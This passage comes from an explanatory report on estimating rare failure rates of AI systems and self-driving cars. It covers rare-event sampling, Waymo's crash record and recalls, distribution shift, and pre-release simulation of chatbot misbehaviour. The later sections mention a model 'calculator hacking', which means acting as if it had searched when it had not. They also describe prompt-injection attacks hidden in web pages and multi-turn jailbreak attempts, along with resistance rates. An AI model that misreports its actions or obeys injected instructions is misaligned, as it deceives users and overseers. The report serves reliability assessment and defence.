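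An assessor can estimate a PFD by drawing queries from the operational profile, estimating θ(x) for each and taking the average. This works well if the risk is spread over many queries. Suppose, though, that the model always fails on one query in 100,000 and never on the others. The PFD is 10⁻⁵, but a sample of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of containing none of the failing queries. If it contains none, the average will be zero, however precisely the assessor measures θ(x). Finding such queries requires rare-event methods that search over inputs, as Wu and Hilton's do.

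Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst queries from the ones already tested. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. The arithmetic is the same as for a run of random tests. If a share g of queries have a failure probability above some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above it is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

Extreme value theory extends the trend among the highest values to estimate g at levels that few or none of the tested queries reach. Angell and colleagues point out that the forecast also needs θ(x) for every tested query. Jones and colleagues found that estimating θ(x) by sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed reply as a stand-in.

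Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of θ(x) instead. They split 7,725 rewritten requests at random, and predictions made from 30 percent of them closely matched the worst cases in the other 70 percent. This test is easier than it seems because each request had 25 rewrites, so nearly every request appeared on both sides of the split. The result shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but leaves open whether it works for unfamiliar ones. The second group was also little more than twice the size of the first, whereas a public chatbot receives billions of queries.

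### Accelerated driving tests

In driving, researchers can average over the profile directly by applying importance sampling to the traffic around the car. Liu, Wang and colleagues do this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). They start with a simulator in which other road users behave as they do in recorded traffic, make some of the simulated drivers attempt dangerous manoeuvres much more often, and reweight the results to match the natural frequencies. The tester doesn't need access to the car's software.

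*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. It estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. The average human driver in Michigan has one every 333,000 miles. Ordinary simulation would have been enough for Autoware, since 100 crashes would take about 33,000 miles at its rate. The accelerated method is needed for a car that drives about as well as a person, for which 100 crashes would take 33 million miles.

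The estimate depends on the simulator using the right real-world frequencies for events. Suppose the simulator's normal rate of dangerous cut-ins by other drivers is once in 100,000 encounters, and the test raises this to once in 100. A crash caused by such a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, each of these crashes should have counted ten times as much, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

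Liu and colleagues checked the simulator against five years of crash data. Their simulated traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in reality, and a similar mix of crash types and locations. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces how people crash into one another, but weaker evidence about how they behave around a car that drives unlike a person. In separate tests of predefined situations, Autoware overreacted to 81 percent of the cars that cut in front of it. The simulated rate of rear-end crashes will be accurate only if the simulated drivers behind Autoware respond to needless braking as real drivers would.

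The simulator also has to represent the car's sensors and physical handling correctly. The researchers drove two real cars on the track, but only to show that the tests were feasible, so there is no real crash rate to compare with the simulated one. The tests covered daytime driving in sun or cloud with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, so they do not support claims about driving at night or in snow.

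Even so, it seems safe to conclude that Autoware was much worse than a human driver in these conditions, because the gap was a thousandfold and would remain even if the simulator had large errors. For a car close to the human rate, a twofold error could determine whether it appeared better or worse than a human. The tests also found faults. Autoware failed 8 of the 14 set situations, and in the wider simulation it sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

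### How low the checks reach

An estimate of 10⁻⁹ is easy to produce and very hard to check. The lowest rates at which researchers have compared each method with a reference value are:

| Method | Event | Lowest rate checked | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | A judge calls the reply harmful | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 direct replies per request |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | A given token appears | About 10⁻⁹ | Calculated from token probabilities |
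| Rewriting texts (Dorman and colleagues) | A given token appears | About 10⁻⁵, in tests by Yang and colleagues | Calculated from token probabilities |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues) | A classifier calls the story toxic | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About a million direct stories |
| Adaptive splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | A given token is the model's first choice | About 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion random inputs |
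| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The code is insecure | A few in 100,000 | Direct counts of at least five failures |
| Accelerated driving (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | The car crashes | None for Autoware | Human crash data, for the simulator only |

The checks near 10⁻⁹ all concern single tokens. A computer can recognise these without error, and the model outputs their probability at each step. For failures that resemble real ones, such as harmful replies and insecure code, the checks reach only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, because nobody has run enough direct samples to go lower. A judge's false alarms also limit how rare a failure can be estimated, because a better sampler does not remove them.

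An assessor can bound the probability of failures that the sampler misses by adding ordinary random tests, but this again requires the many runs that direct sampling needs. If the sampler gives an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and a million direct runs produce no failures, the assessor can claim only that the probability is below about three in a million, at 95 percent confidence, unless there are other grounds to believe that the sampler reaches every important way of failing. More samples from the same sampler cannot provide those grounds, so they have to come from knowledge of how the system works.

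## What robotaxi miles prove and what they miss

Testing a system on millions of ordinary runs is expensive, but a system in daily use produces those runs anyway. These runs also follow the operational profile, because real users choose the demands. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs what is probably the largest public trial of this kind. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

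### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the cars would have to cover three times that distance, about 275 million miles, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

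Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June, so its fleet must have passed 275 million miles in early July. But three people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic, in a collision with at least five other vehicles. In the Phoenix area in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove off, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw the body against an unoccupied Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) and Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* report that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the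 three crashes.

Only the first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, because the third happened after June and in a city not included in the figures. With two fatal crashes instead of none, RAND's target rises to about 580 million miles. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95 percent interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the human figure of 1.09. So there is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. For the same reason, Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes.

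The human average includes deaths in crashes where a driver was blameless, so a fair comparison that leaves out crashes other people caused should do so for both Waymo and human drivers. Leaving them out only for Waymo would give it no failures and an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. If human drivers caused, say, half of the fatal crashes they were involved in, the fair benchmark would fall by half and the target would double to 550 million miles.

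The units also differ, because RAND's figure counts deaths while a fleet operator counts how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles. For police-reported crashes of all kinds in 2022, Waymo gives US rates of 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The human benchmark for involvement in fatal crashes is therefore probably somewhat higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

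### Three serious crashes against 58

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts every crash in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death, whoever was hurt and whoever was at fault. It puts its rate 94.82 percent below the human benchmark and the difference at 55 crashes. Those two figures imply three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. (Two of the three are presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona.)

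Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95 percent interval of 0.0023 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so the whole interval would fall below the human rate even if the benchmark were six times too high.

The evidence varies between cities:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes implied | Expected at the human rate | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
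| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.08 percent |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 33 | below 0.01 percent |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | below 0.01 percent |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | about 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | about 15 percent |

A clean record in Atlanta is weak evidence on its own, since human drivers would match it about one time in seven. Results from the other cities strengthen that evidence only if their roads are similar enough to Atlanta's.

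Waymo's previous release, which covered 220.6 million miles through March 2026, also implies three serious crashes, against 50 expected. The release through December 2025, at about 170 million miles, implies three as well. The fleet therefore seems to have added some 100 million miles without another serious crash. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because there would have been about a one in six chance of seeing none even if the earlier rate had continued. The latest count may also rise, because Waymo takes the severity of a crash from the police report and marks it as unknown until it has that report.

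Crashes that cause any injury are common enough that chance has little effect on the comparison. Waymo's figures imply about 183 of them, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 82 percent. The accuracy of this result depends almost entirely on the human benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo publishes crash figures for both its own cars and human drivers, using methods from peer-reviewed papers that its researchers co-wrote. The figures for its cars come from the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires from every operator of driverless cars. The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and leave out freeways.

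Waymo then weights human drivers' crash rates in each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. An assessor uses the same reweighting to match a test set to an operational profile. It matters because crash rates vary so much by place. The benchmark for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported human crashes in those categories make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

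Other differences are harder to correct. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages, which don't show who drove when. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars. A certifier might reasonably want a sober, attentive driver as the standard, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims suggest that newer cars explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

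### What outside analysts found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a driver would normally report to police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than the human rate, very close to the reduction Waymo itself reports.

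The results varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small. These results depend on the researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they counted 22 percent of 736 federal reports. If they had counted 50 percent more crashes, Waymo's rate would have been about 1.9, still less than half the human rate.

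Much of Waymo's remaining risk comes from rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected at the human rate, and 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines federal reports on driverless cars from several operators, mostly Waymo. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. Sudden braking by the driverless car might provoke some of these crashes, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so they already reduce its advantage over human drivers.

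Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Among comparable crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. When the driverless car carried a passenger, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. That figure applies only to how often a crash causes injury, not to Waymo's whole advantage. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent.

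A more basic objection is that operators write the reports. Jang used a language model to determine from the written accounts which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. The operators' accounts evidently influenced the model, even though Jang instructed it to consider only the contact geometry. An assessor who uses a language model to judge incident reports would face the same problem.

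Counts of minor crashes are the least reliable part of the record. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries. Waymo (2025) concluded that the new rule made its rate for minor damage impossible to compare with human figures, and dropped that comparison. The rule may also explain some of the reported fall in Waymo's crashes per million miles, which the Los Angeles Times puts at about 57 in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026.

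Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that driverless cars are likely much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where their operators now run them. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped. Its current cities get almost no snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

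### Four faults in the same period

While the averages were improving, regulators and local officials were finding specific faults. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district documented 19 times that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus. In one case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that, in certain circumstances, caused a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus to set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm.

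Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district reported five more violations that month, after the update. In December Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, which for software means an update rather than a trip to a garage. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026.

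On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. To turn Waymo's claim into a failure rate, an assessor would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered since March. A thousand encounters without a violation would support an upper limit of about one violation per 330 encounters.

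Flooding exposed a second fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, states that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it could not safely cross. In late April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into such water, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. The car had detected the water but responded to it wrongly.

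Waymo's cars also entered closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times within five weeks in the spring of 2026. In the recall report, NHTSA says the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. These entries could not have affected the comparison with human drivers, because it leaves out freeways. The first entry was in Phoenix, but the Arizona Daily Star found no Phoenix crash related to freeway construction in the federal data.

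In the last case, many cars failed at once. Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Head Topics reports that one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo suspended the service. A crash rate per mile would not count these failures, because the stalled cars hit nothing. Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which another party touched its car, so it would leave out any harm the blocked streets caused elsewhere. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

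The blackout was one demand on the whole fleet, so the 63 cars count as one failure rather than 63 independent ones, as with the OpenAI agents that joined a single attack. Millions of miles driven under working traffic lights provide almost no evidence about how the fleet will handle the next blackout.

### How a low average and a repeatable fault can both be real

Waymo can have a low crash rate and still have a recurring fault, because a high failure rate in a rare situation adds little to the PFD sum.

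Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in 100, and seriously injures a child in one of every 10,000 such violations. (These numbers are invented.) At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would illegally pass about four buses every week but cause a serious injury only once in about 48 years. The fault would add 0.0001 serious crashes per million miles to a measured rate of 0.011, an increase of less than 1 percent.

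No one could use the average to detect such a fault or tell whether a repair had worked. Testing encounters with buses directly would find it easily, since 100 encounters would reveal it about 63 percent of the time and 500 would reveal it more than 99 percent of the time. The fault would also injure more children as the service grew, with a fleet a hundred times larger injuring about two a year at the same rate per mile.

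Miles are a suitable unit for comparing total harm with that of human drivers. For a claim about school buses, each encounter with a stopped bus is a demand, and each violation is a failure even if nobody is hurt. By that standard, Waymo's record was poor in late 2025, although its crash record was excellent. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so a fair comparison would need their rate per encounter. Unlike human drivers, who make many separate mistakes, every Waymo with the same software may repeat the same mistake until an engineer corrects it, which matters for certification.

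### Why software updates complicate the total

The 271.3 million miles span many versions of Waymo's system. The company's downloadable data go back to September 2020, and its engineers have changed the software and the vehicles many times since. An assessor who follows the cautious rule of treating a repaired program as a new one should count only the miles since the last change.

According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the school bus recall covered software versions from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault, so miles driven before that update could not have revealed it. The affected versions were in use for about 11 weeks, which is 44 million miles at the current 4 million miles a week. Without a serious crash, that distance would support an upper limit of 0.068 serious crashes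 per million miles, still well below the human benchmark. But for deaths the limit would be 6.8 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human average. At the current rate, driving RAND's 275 million miles on a single version would take well over a year.

Waymo defends pooling miles from different versions by arguing that smaller samples provide less information, that recent miles already make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely combine versions, and even manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected road safety. It also gives some reason to trust the next version, because the same company using similar methods has repeatedly produced cars that crash less than human drivers do. But that is an inference about Waymo's development process, and any new release might be an exception.

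Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, by testing it against acceptance criteria and assembling a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its use. It does not base that decision on the pooled record, which serves as a later check on the process. The record confirms that this process has kept serious crashes rare, but the process failed to catch the school bus, flood and construction faults.

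## When inputs, users or the model change after testing

A measured failure rate applies to one system under one operational profile, and either can change after the tests. Suppose a system fails on one in 10,000 ordinary requests and one in 100 harder requests, and the harder requests make up 1 percent of use. Its PFD is

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴.

If the harder requests grow to 10 percent of use, the PFD becomes

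0.90 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.10 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³.

Users now encounter more than five times as many failures, although the system itself has not changed. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the tested inputs and later ones.

### What an assessor can still guarantee

Let P(d) be how often each kind of demand arrived at the time of the tests, Q(d) how often it arrives now, and θ(d) the system's failure rate on it, which stays the same. Suppose no tested kind has become more than c times as common, so Q(d) is at most c · P(d). The tested kinds then add at most c · Σ P(d) · θ(d) to the new PFD, which is c times the old PFD. Suppose also that a share e of the new demands are of kinds that nobody tested. These add at most e, even if the system fails on every one. So

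new PFD ≤ c · old PFD + e.

With an old PFD of 10⁻⁴, c = 5 and e = 10⁻³, the new PFD is at most 1.5 × 10⁻³. Two-thirds of this bound comes from untested kinds of demand, although they make up only one demand in 1,000.

The bound can be loose. In the two-group example, the harder requests became ten times as common, so the bound is 2 × 10⁻³, nearly twice the actual rate. An assessor who knows each group's failure rate can recalculate the sum. The bound is more useful to someone who knows only an overall limit, such as the 10⁻⁴ supported by 30,000 random tests with no failures.

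The kinds also have to be narrow enough that θ(d) stays the same. If customers start sending photographs of their bills instead of typing out the charges, the system may fail much more often on "asks why the bill went up", even if that kind is as common as before. The assessor should count the photographs as an untested kind.

An assessor can estimate e from a log. If n₁ kinds of request appeared exactly once among n requests, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is roughly n₁/n, a result that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With 100 such kinds in a log of 100,000 requests, e is about one in 1,000 if use stays the same. Limiting c is harder. A kind that makes up a fifth of use can become at most five times as common, but one that makes up a ten-thousandth could become a thousand times as common if a prompt spread on social media.

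A general measure of how far two profiles differ is nearly useless for strict claims. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two profiles assign to the same set of inputs. A distance of 1 percent allows the failure rate to rise by a percentage point, which happens if 1 percent of use moves from requests the system handles well to requests on which it always fails. A PFD of 10⁻⁴ would then become about 10⁻², a hundred times higher. If that 1 percent of use moved to other easy requests instead, the distance would be the same, but there would be no extra failures.

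### Reweighting, restriction, detection and monitoring

The easiest remedy is to reweight the old test results to match the new profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests this for any existing tests that do not follow the expected use. But requests that used to be rare will have few tests. If 100 of 10,000 old tests came from the harder group and one of them failed, the 95 percent interval for that group's failure rate runs from 0.025 to 5.4 percent. When the group makes up 1 percent of use, the top of that interval adds 0.05 percentage points to the PFD, but at 10 percent of use it adds 0.5.

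Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, worked out where to add tests when self-driving cars enter a new city. They estimate the failure rate of a class with t clean tests as 1/(t + 2), so the estimated PFD is the sum of p/(t + 2) over all classes, where p is the class's current share of use. With 9,900 clean tests on ordinary requests and 100 on harder ones, the estimate rises from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ when the harder requests grow from 1 to 10 percent of use. About 830 more clean tests on harder requests would bring it back down. Tests drawn at random from the new profile would do the same job, but it would take about 6,100 of them. (These are estimates and not upper bounds, and a single failure would spoil them.)

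A company can also restrict the system to conditions it has tested, as Waymo does by keeping to mapped roads. This keeps c and e small, as long as the restriction works. A billing chatbot that should refuse questions on other subjects will sometimes answer them anyway, and those answers count towards e.

A company can loosen restrictions in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts small, calculates a cautious bound on the chance of no failure over a limited period ahead, and expands as failure-free operation improves the bound. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has handled t₀ demands without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of handling t more without failure. A company that wants 95 percent confidence in each stage can therefore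 add one demand for every 19 on record, so it needs 14 stages to double the record. The chance that all 14 pass without a failure is only about half.

Another remedy is a detector that compares each input with the tested ones and sends unfamiliar inputs to a person. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are of untested kinds, and the detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The share e that reaches the system falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and people have to handle about 3 percent of all requests. The 90 percent figure is the least reliable, because the developer can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs that somebody thought to collect. A detector that checks one input at a time also cannot detect that a familiar but difficult kind has become more common. Even when detection works, the system has to respond safely, which Waymo's cars did not always do when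 they detected a flooded road.

Monitoring detects changes in how often a type of input occurs, but slowly. If a type occurs with frequency 10⁻⁵, the chance of missing it in n observations is (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent only after about 300,000 observations. A service with 1,000 conversations a day would need 300 days to collect that many. Detecting that the type's frequency has doubled takes well over a million observations. Haensel and colleagues shorten the wait by combining data from every vehicle in a fleet.

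The delay matters more when the claimed limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is lower. An input type that makes up one in 100,000 demands can add at most one in 100,000 to the PFD. That maximum is negligible against a limit of one in 1,000 but is ten times a limit of one in a million.

### New conditions

Suppose a self-driving car has a clean record in one city and its maker wants to use it in another. The maker has good reason to think the new city is no more dangerous, but isn't certain. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of the old record still counts as evidence. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence.

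In their example, the assessor is 90 percent confident before road testing that the car is a hundred times less deadly than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it is at least no deadlier than they are. RAND's calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles. (Prior belief can also make the task harder. With only 10 percent initial confidence, the car needs 476 million miles.) After the 69 million miles in the old city, the new city requires:

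| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | about 19 million |
| 80 percent | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1 percent costs 19 million miles. To see why, let a be the assessor's initial confidence in the car, b the confidence that the new city is no worse, p the human death rate per mile, m the clean miles in the old city and n those in the new one. Leaving out some very small terms, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is

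g / (g + exp(−pn) · [(1 − a) · exp(−pm) + (1 − b)]), where g = a + b − 1.

Miles driven in the old city reduce the doubt about the car, 1 − a, but only miles in the new city can reduce the doubt about the comparison, 1 − b. If b is 80 percent, the requirement never falls below about 160 million miles, however long the old record is. In the worst case, the car is almost perfect in the old city and just misses the limit in the new one, and a very long clean record in the old city fits that case well.

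*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Adverse situations fall from 14 to 9 percent of driving, so the paper assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. It finds that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit of winter evidence levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 rises from 84.4 percent without winter evidence to 89.9 percent with 1,000 winter scenarios.

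Those percentages seem too high for a true worst case, because a prior that satisfies all the stated conditions gives 82.7 percent without winter evidence. This doesn't affect the levelling off, which follows from the doubt about the comparison. The fall from 14 to 9 percent only moderately supports that comparison, because summer may bring more of a hazard that the car handles badly, such as cyclists.

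Insurers have to set a price when a robotaxi company enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The model estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of its own record and that of all the cities together. In a simplified version, the weight on a city's own record is

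Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

where N is its number of crashes and τ measures how much cities differ. The weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the pooled record. Pooling predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. That supports carrying evidence across cities, but four cities say little about how unusual a fifth might be. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve before a more refined measure of similarity between cities showed a clear benefit.

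### A new version of the system

The calculation for a new city also works for a new version in the same city, with b as the confidence that the update made nothing worse. High values of b are hard to justify from past updates alone. If ten earlier updates all made the system no worse, the rule of succession (the source of Haensel's 1/(t + 2)) gives the next one an 11/12, or 92 percent, chance of doing the same. It would take 98 such updates to reach 99 percent. Jang treats every software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. Waymo's school bus fault apparently began with an update.

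Zhao considers the version of a language model service to include its weights, hidden instructions, sampling settings, document search, filters and routing of requests between models. Zhao cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved very differently. The assessor also has to record the judge's version, because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service has not changed.

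AI companies already argue that a new model is low-risk by comparing it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying properties. Any mistake in the earlier judgement would carry over to the new one. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

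OpenAI has tested how well a company can predict a new model's failure rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used a judge model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

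Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation's predictions were right 92 percent of the time. Predictions from the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. This strongly supports Zhao's view that hard test sets do not measure reliability in use.

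The simulation did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. This suggests that old failure rates predict those of a similar new version quite well. But certifiers worry mostly about the rates that change, and for those that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

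The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

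Out-of-date usage data increased the error surprisingly little. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The result applies to ordinary chat, and they warn against relying on it when a model gains new abilities or tools. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although OpenAI adjusted its hidden instructions during that time.

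This kind of simulation cannot rule out very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing among a million simulated ones.

Much smaller simulations can still catch gross mistakes in a new version. The digital bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes before a release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these runs exposed failed calls to the bank's tools and a server set up without the component that reads such calls. A hundred conversations without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 percent. The simulation also uses stand-ins for any tools that could change an account, so it does not test how the real ones behave.

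### Adversaries

An attacker looks for inputs on which the system fails and sends those. The bound for a shifted profile doesn't help, because an attacker can repeatedly send an input that nobody has sent before. In the PFD sum, the highest θ(d) that the attacker can find replaces the average of θ(d) over the profile. For a language model, this value can be far above the average, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

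A claim that a system resists attackers has to specify their methods, their access and how many attempts they get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does part of this for attempts to talk the model out of its safety training over several messages. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

The same card reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. This means that an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts, up from 18, to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, but a program can still make that many in minutes.

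Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer than 330 attempts. But if the 0.21 percent of successes all come from a few vulnerable tasks, repeating the attack on any other task will never work. The result also depends on which attacker is used. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, so in its test on a fixed set of attacks, it took half the prompts from a different attacker not used in training. This is a fair check of whether the model can resist attackers other than the one it was trained against, although it cannot cover every method people will invent after release.

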